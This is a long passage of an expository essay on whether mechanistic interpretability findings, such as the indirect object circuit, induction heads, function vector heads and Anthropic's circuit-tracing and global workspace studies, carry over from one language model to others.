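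As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts probably overstate the difficulty for careful studies. Two explanations count as different even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. The researchers also accepted a circuit if it gave the right answers alone, without checking how the network behaved when the circuit was removed. Wang and colleagues' completeness test includes that check. XOR has only four input combinations, so there is little behaviour to distinguish one explanation from another. Networks trained to compute several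 functions at once had fewer valid explanations, though this held only up to about four functions.

Méloux and colleagues concede that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what a model will do or helps people control it. By that standard, two explanations that make the same predictions on every input are equally good. If their predictions differ on some input, researchers can test the model on it, which is how Nainani and colleagues discovered that the three-step algorithm was incomplete.

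### Whether other data is the better request

A reviewer who asks for other data usually has a better case than one who asks for other models. A claim about how GPT-2 small works already covers its behavior on different inputs, but it implies nothing about Llama. Studying a second model could also have left some of these errors undetected. If researchers had studied a second network using only Quora questions, they might well have found another neuron that seemed to detect song titles.

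The choice of data matters more than the amount. More sentences from Wang and colleagues' templates would not have shown what happens when both names are repeated. The DoubleIO prompts were informative because they tested a definite prediction of the algorithm, and the prediction was wrong. A reviewer's request for "more datasets" that doesn't say what could go wrong is weak in much the same way as a request for more models without a reason.

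Authors can reasonably reply that they can limit a claim to certain inputs just as they can limit it to one model. The circuit was still 90% faithful on the original kind of prompt, and S2 Hacking did not occur there. If the prompts and the ablation together define the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, then the DoubleIO prompts are a new task, and a reviewer who asks for results on them is asking for a second study, just as a reviewer who asks for results on Llama is.

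This reply works for the faithfulness score, which was always an average over particular prompts, but it works less well for the algorithm. "Discard any name that occurs more than once" is a rule about names, and a reader would not guess that it applies only when a single name is repeated. The authors could add that condition, but they would learn of it only by testing other prompts.

Studying only one model is also a different kind of limit from studying only fifteen sentence templates. A model is a complete object that someone can download and use, so an account of it can be complete too. The templates are a small and somewhat arbitrary selection from everything that people might type into it, so a paper that covers only those templates may be accurate but explains only a small part of how the model handles names.

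Testing a circuit on other data cannot replace testing other models when the claim is about language models in general or about the effects of training, such as the suggestion that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

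## Looking for the same circuit in other models

Researchers have looked for the same mechanisms in closely related models, in larger and smaller models of one family, and in models with different architectures. They often find components that do the same job, but usually in different places, sometimes in different numbers, and occasionally with the opposite effect on the model's answer. The more two models differ, the harder it is to say why their circuits differ.

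### Sibling models

Trott looked for one of the simplest components, a head that attends to the previous token. He used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes 36 models. He gave them sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training and scored every head as follows:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

Here $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that goes from token $i$ to token $j$, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1.

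The best score in each model rose sharply around training step 1,000 of 143,000, after about two billion tokens of text. Trott correlated these score curves for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, the score rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and it peaked higher.

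The correlations are less impressive than they look because most of the 16 measurements come from the first 1,000 steps, before or just as the heads form, and any two curves that stay low and then jump at about the same time will correlate strongly. The real finding is that the jumps happen at about the same time. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and the only pattern shared across model sizes was a weak preference for the middle layers. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test whether they affect the model's predictions.

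Matching individual neurons is a stricter test. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each sibling whose activations correlated with it best. With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will match fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of the sibling's neurons:

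$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

In this formula, $M$ is the set of siblings, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a random mixture. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold, just over 1%. The share in GPT-2 small was 4.16%, and they found the difference surprising.

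The few neurons that passed usually had a clear function. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, another is active in medical texts, and a third makes the model less likely to predict numbers that could be recent years. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons remained so at later stages. Ablating them significantly increased the models' loss, so the models rely on them.

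Less than 95% of each network may be unique. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled place to put the threshold. Two sibling networks may also represent the same information but divide it among their neurons differently, which a search for matching pairs of neurons would miss. Some earlier research, mostly on image-recognition networks, suggests that this happens.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five other models of the same architecture on the indirect object task. The models were all between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. In each model they took the 14 most influential attention heads and tested all 16,384 possible subsets. For each subset, they patched in the heads' activations from a second prompt and checked whether the model switched to the second prompt's answer. The smallest subset that worked reliably had three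 heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models.

The other five models share a training recipe that GPT-2 small does not, and they differ from one another only in seed. The result was two heads in all five, but when He and colleagues required the switch to succeed more than 95% of the time, some needed two heads and others three. A small change in success rate can alter this count if it crosses the threshold. In one model, the count at 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed about the same.

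The researchers found more variety among 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They trained each network to track whether it had seen an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Equal accuracy is therefore poor evidence that networks have the same circuit, even when they differ only by chance.

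The head counts do not show whether sibling models choose between the names in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small mainly tracks the position of the repeated name. A sibling model could also need two or three heads to carry the answer but track the name itself rather than its position.

### Other sizes and other stages of training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether a circuit survives further training and whether larger models use it too. They studied EleutherAI's Pythia models, which come in a range of sizes, with 154 released versions of each saved during training on 300 billion tokens. In models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers found circuits for four tasks: indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing a year later than the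 one in the prompt, and making a verb agree with its subject. They used an automated method to score every connection and kept the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance.

The components formed at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after two billion tokens of training. Name movers appeared after two to eight billion, just before or while the models learned the indirect object task.

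The heads performing each function then changed. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after four billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a sequence such as "Friday" after "Thursday", stopped doing so, and a head in another layer took over. The model's accuracy hardly changed. A paper's list of the heads in a circuit at 20 billion tokens would have been out of date by the end of training.

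Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm changed along with the heads. They worked out the indirect object circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M and split it into three steps: heads that detect repetition feed into the S-inhibition heads, these influence the name movers, and the name movers and copy suppression heads set the logits. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every component that could have performed it. A ratio near 100% suggests that other components contribute little. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and at every stage of training they tested after the circuit had formed.

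This is good evidence that one algorithm persists even as individual heads change, though at a ratio of 50%, other components still account for half of a step. The models also differed in some details. Unlike other sizes, Pythia-160M did not use duplicate token heads. Larger models generally had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

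The effect of the copy suppression heads differs more between families. These heads lower the logits of words that have already appeared in the text and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small they are the negative name movers, which work against the right answer. In Pythia much the same heads help, because both names are already likely candidates by that stage and the heads push down the one that has appeared more often. Sun and Toneva's congruity scores fit this pattern, since they were high within each family but low between GPT-2 and Pythia.

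The paper's title refers to LLMs in general, but every model studied is a Pythia model trained on the same text. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this and add that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Small networks trained on arithmetic show that even an easy task can be solved by several algorithms. Researchers can often fully work out what such a network does, so they can compare the algorithms directly. Gurnee and colleagues cite two studies from 2023. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues found that networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. *A Toy Model of Universality*, by Chughtai and colleagues, reported "mixed evidence" for the universality hypothesis.

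Zhong and colleagues' task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock: on a 12-hour dial, 10 plus 8 is 6. Their networks represent each number as a point on a circle. If the two numbers are at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the answer is at angle $\alpha + \beta$. One algorithm, the clock, finds that angle by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

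The other, the pizza, starts by averaging the two points, which gives

$$\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to recognise the line. On the 12-hour dial, 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 10 and 8 all give 6, and their midpoints lie on one line. Unlike the clock method, the pizza method has a weakness when the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial, because $\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}$ is then zero and the midpoint is at the centre, where it doesn't indicate a line.

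Small changes to a network's design or starting weights can determine which algorithm it learns. Researchers who study one network could therefore describe the clock algorithm correctly but be wrong to say that networks in general add this way. Chughtai and colleagues' result is less discouraging, because their networks drew on a common family of solutions, although which members each network learned was largely arbitrary. A claim about the family could then hold for every network even though a description of one circuit would not.

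These networks show that researchers cannot assume two models use the same algorithm just because they perform the same task. But the networks are tiny and learn only one task, so they are not evidence of how often language models differ in this way.

### Two designs of attention

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that a model's attention design affects its circuits more than its size does. In standard multi-head attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head still has its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values. The output of head $i$ in both designs is

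$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_{g(i)}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{g(i)}$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the size of each key, and softmax is the formula that turns logits into probabilities. With multi-head attention, $g(i)$ is simply $i$. With grouped-query attention, $g(i)$ is the number of the group to which head $i$ belongs. A model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory while it writes, so sharing them saves memory. Pythia uses multi-head attention, and Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses grouped-query attention. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values, so each set serves six heads.

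Venkatesh tested three models from each family, with between 160 million and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. In each model he ablated the most important heads one after another and counted how many ablations it took to reduce performance by 80%.

| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
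|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeated sequence | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts that each model knows | 135, 36, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Facts that the whole family knows | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh summarises this as one or two heads with grouped-query attention and tens to hundreds with multi-head attention. That describes factual recall fairly well, but the Pythia models needed only two to five ablations on the indirect object task, and two of the Qwen models needed six on repeated sequences. The number of ablations also depended heavily on the choice of facts. Pythia-6.9B needed four on the facts it knew and 93 on the easier facts that all three Pythia models knew. The paper's text also gives eight ablations for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but its table gives one.

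Counting ablations understates how many heads are disabled in Qwen, because ablating one shared set of values disables every head in its group, six or seven in these models. On the indirect object task, a single ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B therefore disables six heads, while Pythia-1.4B loses most of its performance after two heads are disabled. If the six ablations on repeated sequences each hit a different group, they disabled 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. Only the gap in factual recall is clearly too large for this difference in counting to explain.

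Another doubt is that disabling the critical group in the two larger Qwen models may harm them in general instead of removing a circuit for names or facts. The group is in the first layer for both names and facts, and everything later in the network depends on that layer's output. One group is also a large share of the layer's heads, half in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a quarter in Qwen2.5-7B. Venkatesh's control on the indirect object task, which ablated a random head in the middle of the network, does not rule out general harm.

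Venkatesh also did not separate attention design from model family. His six models include only one family with each design. Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer, and training procedure, and he used a different prompt format for each on the factual task. He concedes in the limitations section that isolating the effect of attention design would take matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. His results support the conclusion that circuits in these two families respond differently to ablation, which is a narrower claim than the title makes.

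### The same task in three families of heads

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for any one token. Xu picked out heads by their attention patterns, following Wang and colleagues' classes, then ablated each group and recorded how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. In each model, a different group was the main cause of the correct prediction.

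| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Group Xu identifies as the main cause | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | Previous token heads | 82 points |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | S-inhibition heads | 32 points |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | Name movers | 18 points |

Xu repeated the exercise on three other tasks, including choosing a later year and continuing a sequence such as the days of the week. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main cause with a similar effect. The procedure for finding heads worked in every model, but it identified a different circuit each time.

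The circuits may have more in common than this ranking suggests. Ablating the S-inhibition heads also lowered Pythia's accuracy by 33 points. In OLMoE, it left accuracy unchanged but reduced the average logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu's accuracy figure combines whether the model predicts a name at all with whether it chooses the right one, which the ICLR reviewer asked Wang and colleagues to separate. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, and by that measure OLMoE also depends on its S-inhibition heads. These heads therefore contribute in all three models, though to different degrees.

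Redundancy can also make a comparison misleading. Ablating Pythia's name movers alone improved accuracy by 7 points, which would suggest that they do nothing useful. Ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads cut accuracy by 53 points and made the model score the wrong name higher on average. Tigges and colleagues, who traced routes between heads instead of removing one group at a time, found that name movers and copy suppression heads were central in Pythia models. The disagreement may come from the methods rather than the models.

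Xu's results also call for some caution because he reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, little better than chance. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, and He and colleagues also found the model highly accurate. Something in Xu's set-up apparently lowered GPT-2 small's accuracy, and it may have affected his figures for the other models too.

### Induction heads in 2022

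Researchers have looked for induction heads in more models than almost any other component. These heads predict that a token will be followed by whatever followed it last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that they might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of the prompt.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. It tracked this difference through the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, and induction heads formed in the same short period. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5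 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. After the jump, models were better at finishing the name "Dursleys" when it had already appeared in a passage from *Harry Potter*. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Two events at the same point in training could have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form induction heads, because they rely on an earlier layer to record which token came before each position. The researchers let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one:

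$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position $j$, and training sets the mixing proportion $\sigma(\alpha)$, which lies between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small models, ablating induction heads also greatly reduced in-context learning.

The researchers had no ablations for their larger models. They described their evidence for those models as correlational, called the case for a majority role circumstantial, and warned against extrapolating from small models to much larger ones. They also trained each of the 34 models only once.

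Later work has confirmed that the heads are common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found them in all eight small open models it examined. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98 for attending to the expected token, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. *Towards Universality* (2024) reports a similar mechanism, with slight differences, in Mamba, which has no attention heads.

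Whether researchers find a circuit can depend on how they test for it. Pythia-160M had the highest score of the eight small models, yet Venkatesh reports that it has no measurable induction circuit. He judged the circuit by whether the model predicted the repeated token, and Pythia-160M did far worse than random guessing on his sequences. A head can attend to the right token without the model making the right prediction, though a result that poor may also indicate a problem with the test.

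Attention heads with the same function can also use different mechanisms. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, an induction head attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current token. They saw signs of another method in GPT-2. In this method, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. Their own models handle positions differently, so they could not use this method.

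### How later work reduced their role

Many researchers came to regard induction heads as the main mechanism behind few-shot learning, in which a model completes a new example of a task after seeing a few in its prompt. A prompt might list France and Paris, then Japan and Tokyo, then Egypt. Literal copying cannot produce "Cairo" because the word is not in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the heads might also match and copy more abstract patterns.

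*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) described a different mechanism. Certain attention heads produce a compact representation of a task, such as "give the capital". Adding this function vector to the model's activations makes the model perform the task without examples. In GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, some of these heads did not behave like induction heads on repeated random text.

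Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that it no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on proper prompts for that task and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose:

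$$S(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

In this formula $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}$ is head $a$'s average output, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$.

The top 2% of heads by function vector score hardly overlapped with the top 2% of induction heads, and in seven of the 12 models they did not overlap at all. But a typical function vector head still had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of the heads in its model, so ablating the strongest induction heads could accidentally remove part of the function vector mechanism.

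Yin and Steinhardt first found that removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the experiment but spared any induction heads that were also among the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, but function vector heads mattered increasingly more than induction heads as model size grew.

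In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, induction heads had a larger effect than function vector heads on the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, though their lead shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had used this gap as their measure. The later results therefore still favour induction heads on that measure, but they undermine the inference from it to few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues had noted that researchers used the term "in-context learning" for both, and that few-shot learning received more attention.

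*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models, with function vector heads mattering more for few-shot tasks and induction heads mattering more for the drop in loss. Induction heads were also more important in models that had gained layers during training or that ran the same layers repeatedly. On some tasks, induction heads can be essential. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn patterns in artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance, and one with 3 billion did only somewhat better.

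Induction heads may also matter during training in a way that ablating a finished model cannot reveal. In the Pythia models, they emerged around step 1,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps models develop the more complex function vector mechanism.

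Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the difference between their findings and those of Olsson and colleagues to the choice of measure. They attribute the rest to the correlation between the two kinds of head and to the small size of the models in which researchers had done ablations. The number of models was not the main problem, since Olsson and colleagues studied 34, nearly three times as many as Yin and Steinhardt. It would have been much more useful for a reviewer in 2022 to request few-shot tasks, or ablations in one large model, than to request ten more small models, which would probably have shown the same result.

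### What carries over and what does not

A component's basic job transfers best to other models, especially if that job helps predict almost any text. The clearest examples are heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. These heads also form at fairly similar points in training. Most of the evidence for this comes from Pythia models trained on the same text, which could explain the agreement, but Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed after a similar number of tokens in their own models. When they retrained some small models on books alone, the heads still formed in a sudden jump.

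An algorithm with several such components can stay the same across a model family, as the indirect object circuit does in Pythia. The evidence across families is mixed, and even nearly identical networks can learn different algorithms, as the arithmetic networks did. The position and number of heads transfer poorly. Both can change between seeds, and even within a single model as training continues.

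A component's importance is the hardest thing to predict from one model. Induction heads exist in small and large models, but they account for a smaller share of few-shot learning in larger ones. Copy suppression heads make the correct name less likely in GPT-2 small but more likely in Pythia. Finding a matching attention pattern in a second model shows only that the component exists there. Measuring what it contributes requires ablating it in that model.

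## What the demand costs: time, access and the kind of work that gets done

Extending a case study to a second model means repeating the ablations and often redoing much of the interpretation. Some interpretability researchers think the field would learn more if that time were spent on the first model. They argue this partly from a view of how young sciences make progress, and partly from practical facts about labour and who has access to which models' internals.

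### The argument from a young field

Olah and Jermyn, who work at Anthropic, observe that nearly all researchers trained in mature disciplines, where people already agree on what to measure. For example, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of gravity to a few, so a gravitational-wave experiment can test general relativity against a specific rival with one well-chosen measurement. By contrast, no physicist in the 1800s had thought of nuclear reactions as an explanation for the Sun's energy, and careful measurements designed to choose among the existing explanations would probably not have led anyone to them.

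Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is closer to the second case, since researchers still debate whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features at all. They therefore distrust precise measurements of an unproven metric. Their own team made the mistake of trusting such measurements for a method that splits activations into features. The summary statistics looked very promising, and the researchers didn't realize the statistics were misleading until they inspected the features themselves.

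They also suspect that researchers like summary statistics because these are easy to defend. Someone who presents results in a familiar format is, at worst, "still doing science". Similarly, a table with one score for each of ten models may satisfy a reviewer more easily than a long description of one model, even if nobody knows what the score means.

### What a striking pattern proves

Olah and Jermyn rely on what they call the signal of structure instead of significance tests. This signal is a pattern too intricate to be noise or to come from anything but the object under study. Their examples include the cells that Robert Hooke drew under his microscope, the elaborate shapes that the DeepDream technique produces when it alters images to activate a network more strongly, and the arrangement of weights between the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

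Evidence of this kind can be sound even when it is cherry-picked. If Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects and reported only the cells, the cells would still have been real. Olah and Jermyn also give a case where this reasoning fails. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer. Some look highly structured, but much of that structure comes from the original image. A researcher could check for this without a second trained model by scrambling the network's weights. If the map hardly changes, the network did not supply the structure.

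Even a striking pattern does not show how common a structure is. Hooke published his drawings of cells in 1665, but biologists did not propose that all plants and animals consist of cells until the late 1830s, after looking at many more organisms. The small networks that learned modular addition are a more worrying example. A network that uses the clock algorithm arranges numbers in a striking circle, but a nearly identical network may use the pizza algorithm instead.

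The argument is also mainly an objection to premature metrics, and researchers can study several networks without them. Olah and colleagues did not need a settled measure of similarity to look for curve detectors in four image-recognition networks. A reviewer could ask for a similar check of a second network without requiring a similarity score.

Some critics reject the premise that the field is young. Research on explaining machine learning models and inferring causes from data is older than the term "mechanistic interpretability", and these critics say interpretability researchers mostly ignore it and repeat its known failures. If they are right, researchers cannot excuse a missing control by saying that nobody yet knows what to check. Jonas and Kording raised a related doubt in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying standard neuroscience methods to a chip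 that engineers already understood. The methods revealed interesting structure but did not explain how the chip processes information. Researchers can therefore find a real pattern and still be far from an explanation, which fits Olah and Jermyn's own warning about how easily qualitative researchers fool themselves.

### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most ambitious example of this approach is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined only Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. It used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, which first applied the method to a smaller, 18-layer model.

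Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Many of its 30 million features correspond to a recognisable concept, and only a few features are active at a time. For each prompt, the researchers combined the substitute with the original model's attention patterns and added correction terms wherever the substitute's activations differed from the original's. They then drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose links show how strongly one feature influences another. They removed the weakest nodes and links, then grouped related features by hand.

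Such a graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed features in the real model. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku output "Sacramento".

The researchers also studied rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. They had expected Haiku to improvise each line and find a rhyme at the end. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed earlier words in the second line as well as the last one. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for a new final word, and Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about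 half of the poems they investigated. Either Haiku does not always plan, or the transcoder lacks some of the relevant features.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features that seemed to work across languages, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. When the researchers replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language.

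The poetry result is the better argument for depth. A researcher who expected improvisation would have had little reason to include the line break in a standard test, and running that test on ten models would not have revealed the planning. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "existence proofs", refer to a single "large language model" in their title, and set narrow limits on their claims. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, the published examples are successes, and the tools shaped which behaviours they could study. The method also doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. The paper leaves open whether the same mechanisms exist in other models.

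Later criticism concerns the tool. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed, in a small logical network with a known mechanism, that a transcoder can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. The transcoder's outputs still match the network's, and common training penalties encourage the change. Preliminary evidence suggests a similar problem in real language models, where two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found both the two-step path through Texas and a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". This criticism casts more doubt on the direct path than on the two-step path, because the known error creates shortcuts and the Texas swap worked in the real model.

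A second model would not necessarily expose such an error, because the same tool could make it again. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on different mixtures of languages. They too found features shared across languages, with language-specific processing to produce the output. This makes it less likely that shared features are peculiar to Haiku, but the study used the same kind of transcoder, so the same error could affect its result.

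### Who can open which model

Nobody outside Anthropic can independently repeat the Haiku experiments, because the company has not released the model's weights. Anthropic's researchers face the same barrier with other companies' closed models, so Lindsey and colleagues could not normally have traced rhymes in a competitor's comparable commercial model if a reviewer had asked. The ACL's rules discourage reviewers from requesting experiments on closed models without a good reason, but they don't help readers who want to check a study of such a model.

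Outsiders can use circuit tracing on open models. In Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen, the lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, says that people can do interpretability research without a large computing cluster, and that some open models run on a laptop. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit-tracing tools* describes a public release of software for drawing the graphs, with examples from Google's Gemma models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring how models work internally, offers ready-made cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and points to training software for people with few graphics processors. Goodfire, another company, trained its own transcoders for *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* and largely followed Anthropic's procedure.

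These resources make it easier to test the method than the findings. Models with one or two billion parameters may lack the behaviour being studied, and Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work that found no evidence of planning in small models. If a researcher found no planned rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, that would not contradict any of their claims about Haiku.

### A partial replication of the global workspace paper

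In July 2026 Anthropic published a study with a broader claim in its title, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many separate processes at once. The researchers looked for representations in language models that play a similar functional role and took no position on whether models have experiences.

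Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The fraction describes how a small change to this vector alters the final layer at position $t'$, which is either the same position or a later one. The researchers averaged this over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. When they prompted the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high just before the answer. Swapping the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby".

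They also split each concept's representation into the part the lens captures and the remainder. The captured part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Yet swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers confirmed the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses. This is a wider range of models than in the 2025 study, but all four are Anthropic's Claude models, so they add little independent evidence for a claim about language models in general.

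Anthropic invited outside experts to comment before publication, and their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One of the experts, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba.

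| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Division of the layers into distinct bands | Similar but less clean |
| Concepts shared across languages | Replicated |
| Recall of facts in two steps | Weak, and swapping the final answer worked better |
| Rhyming poems and arithmetic | Failed |

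Nanda considers the core claims replicated. He accepts that models store intermediate results in some kind of shared working memory, but he is less sure of the finer details and suspects that some may not apply to other models. He attributes the weak result on facts to questions that were too easy, and says that experimenter error or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures on poems and arithmetic. The failures could therefore mean that Claude and Qwen work differently, or only that the test did not suit Qwen.

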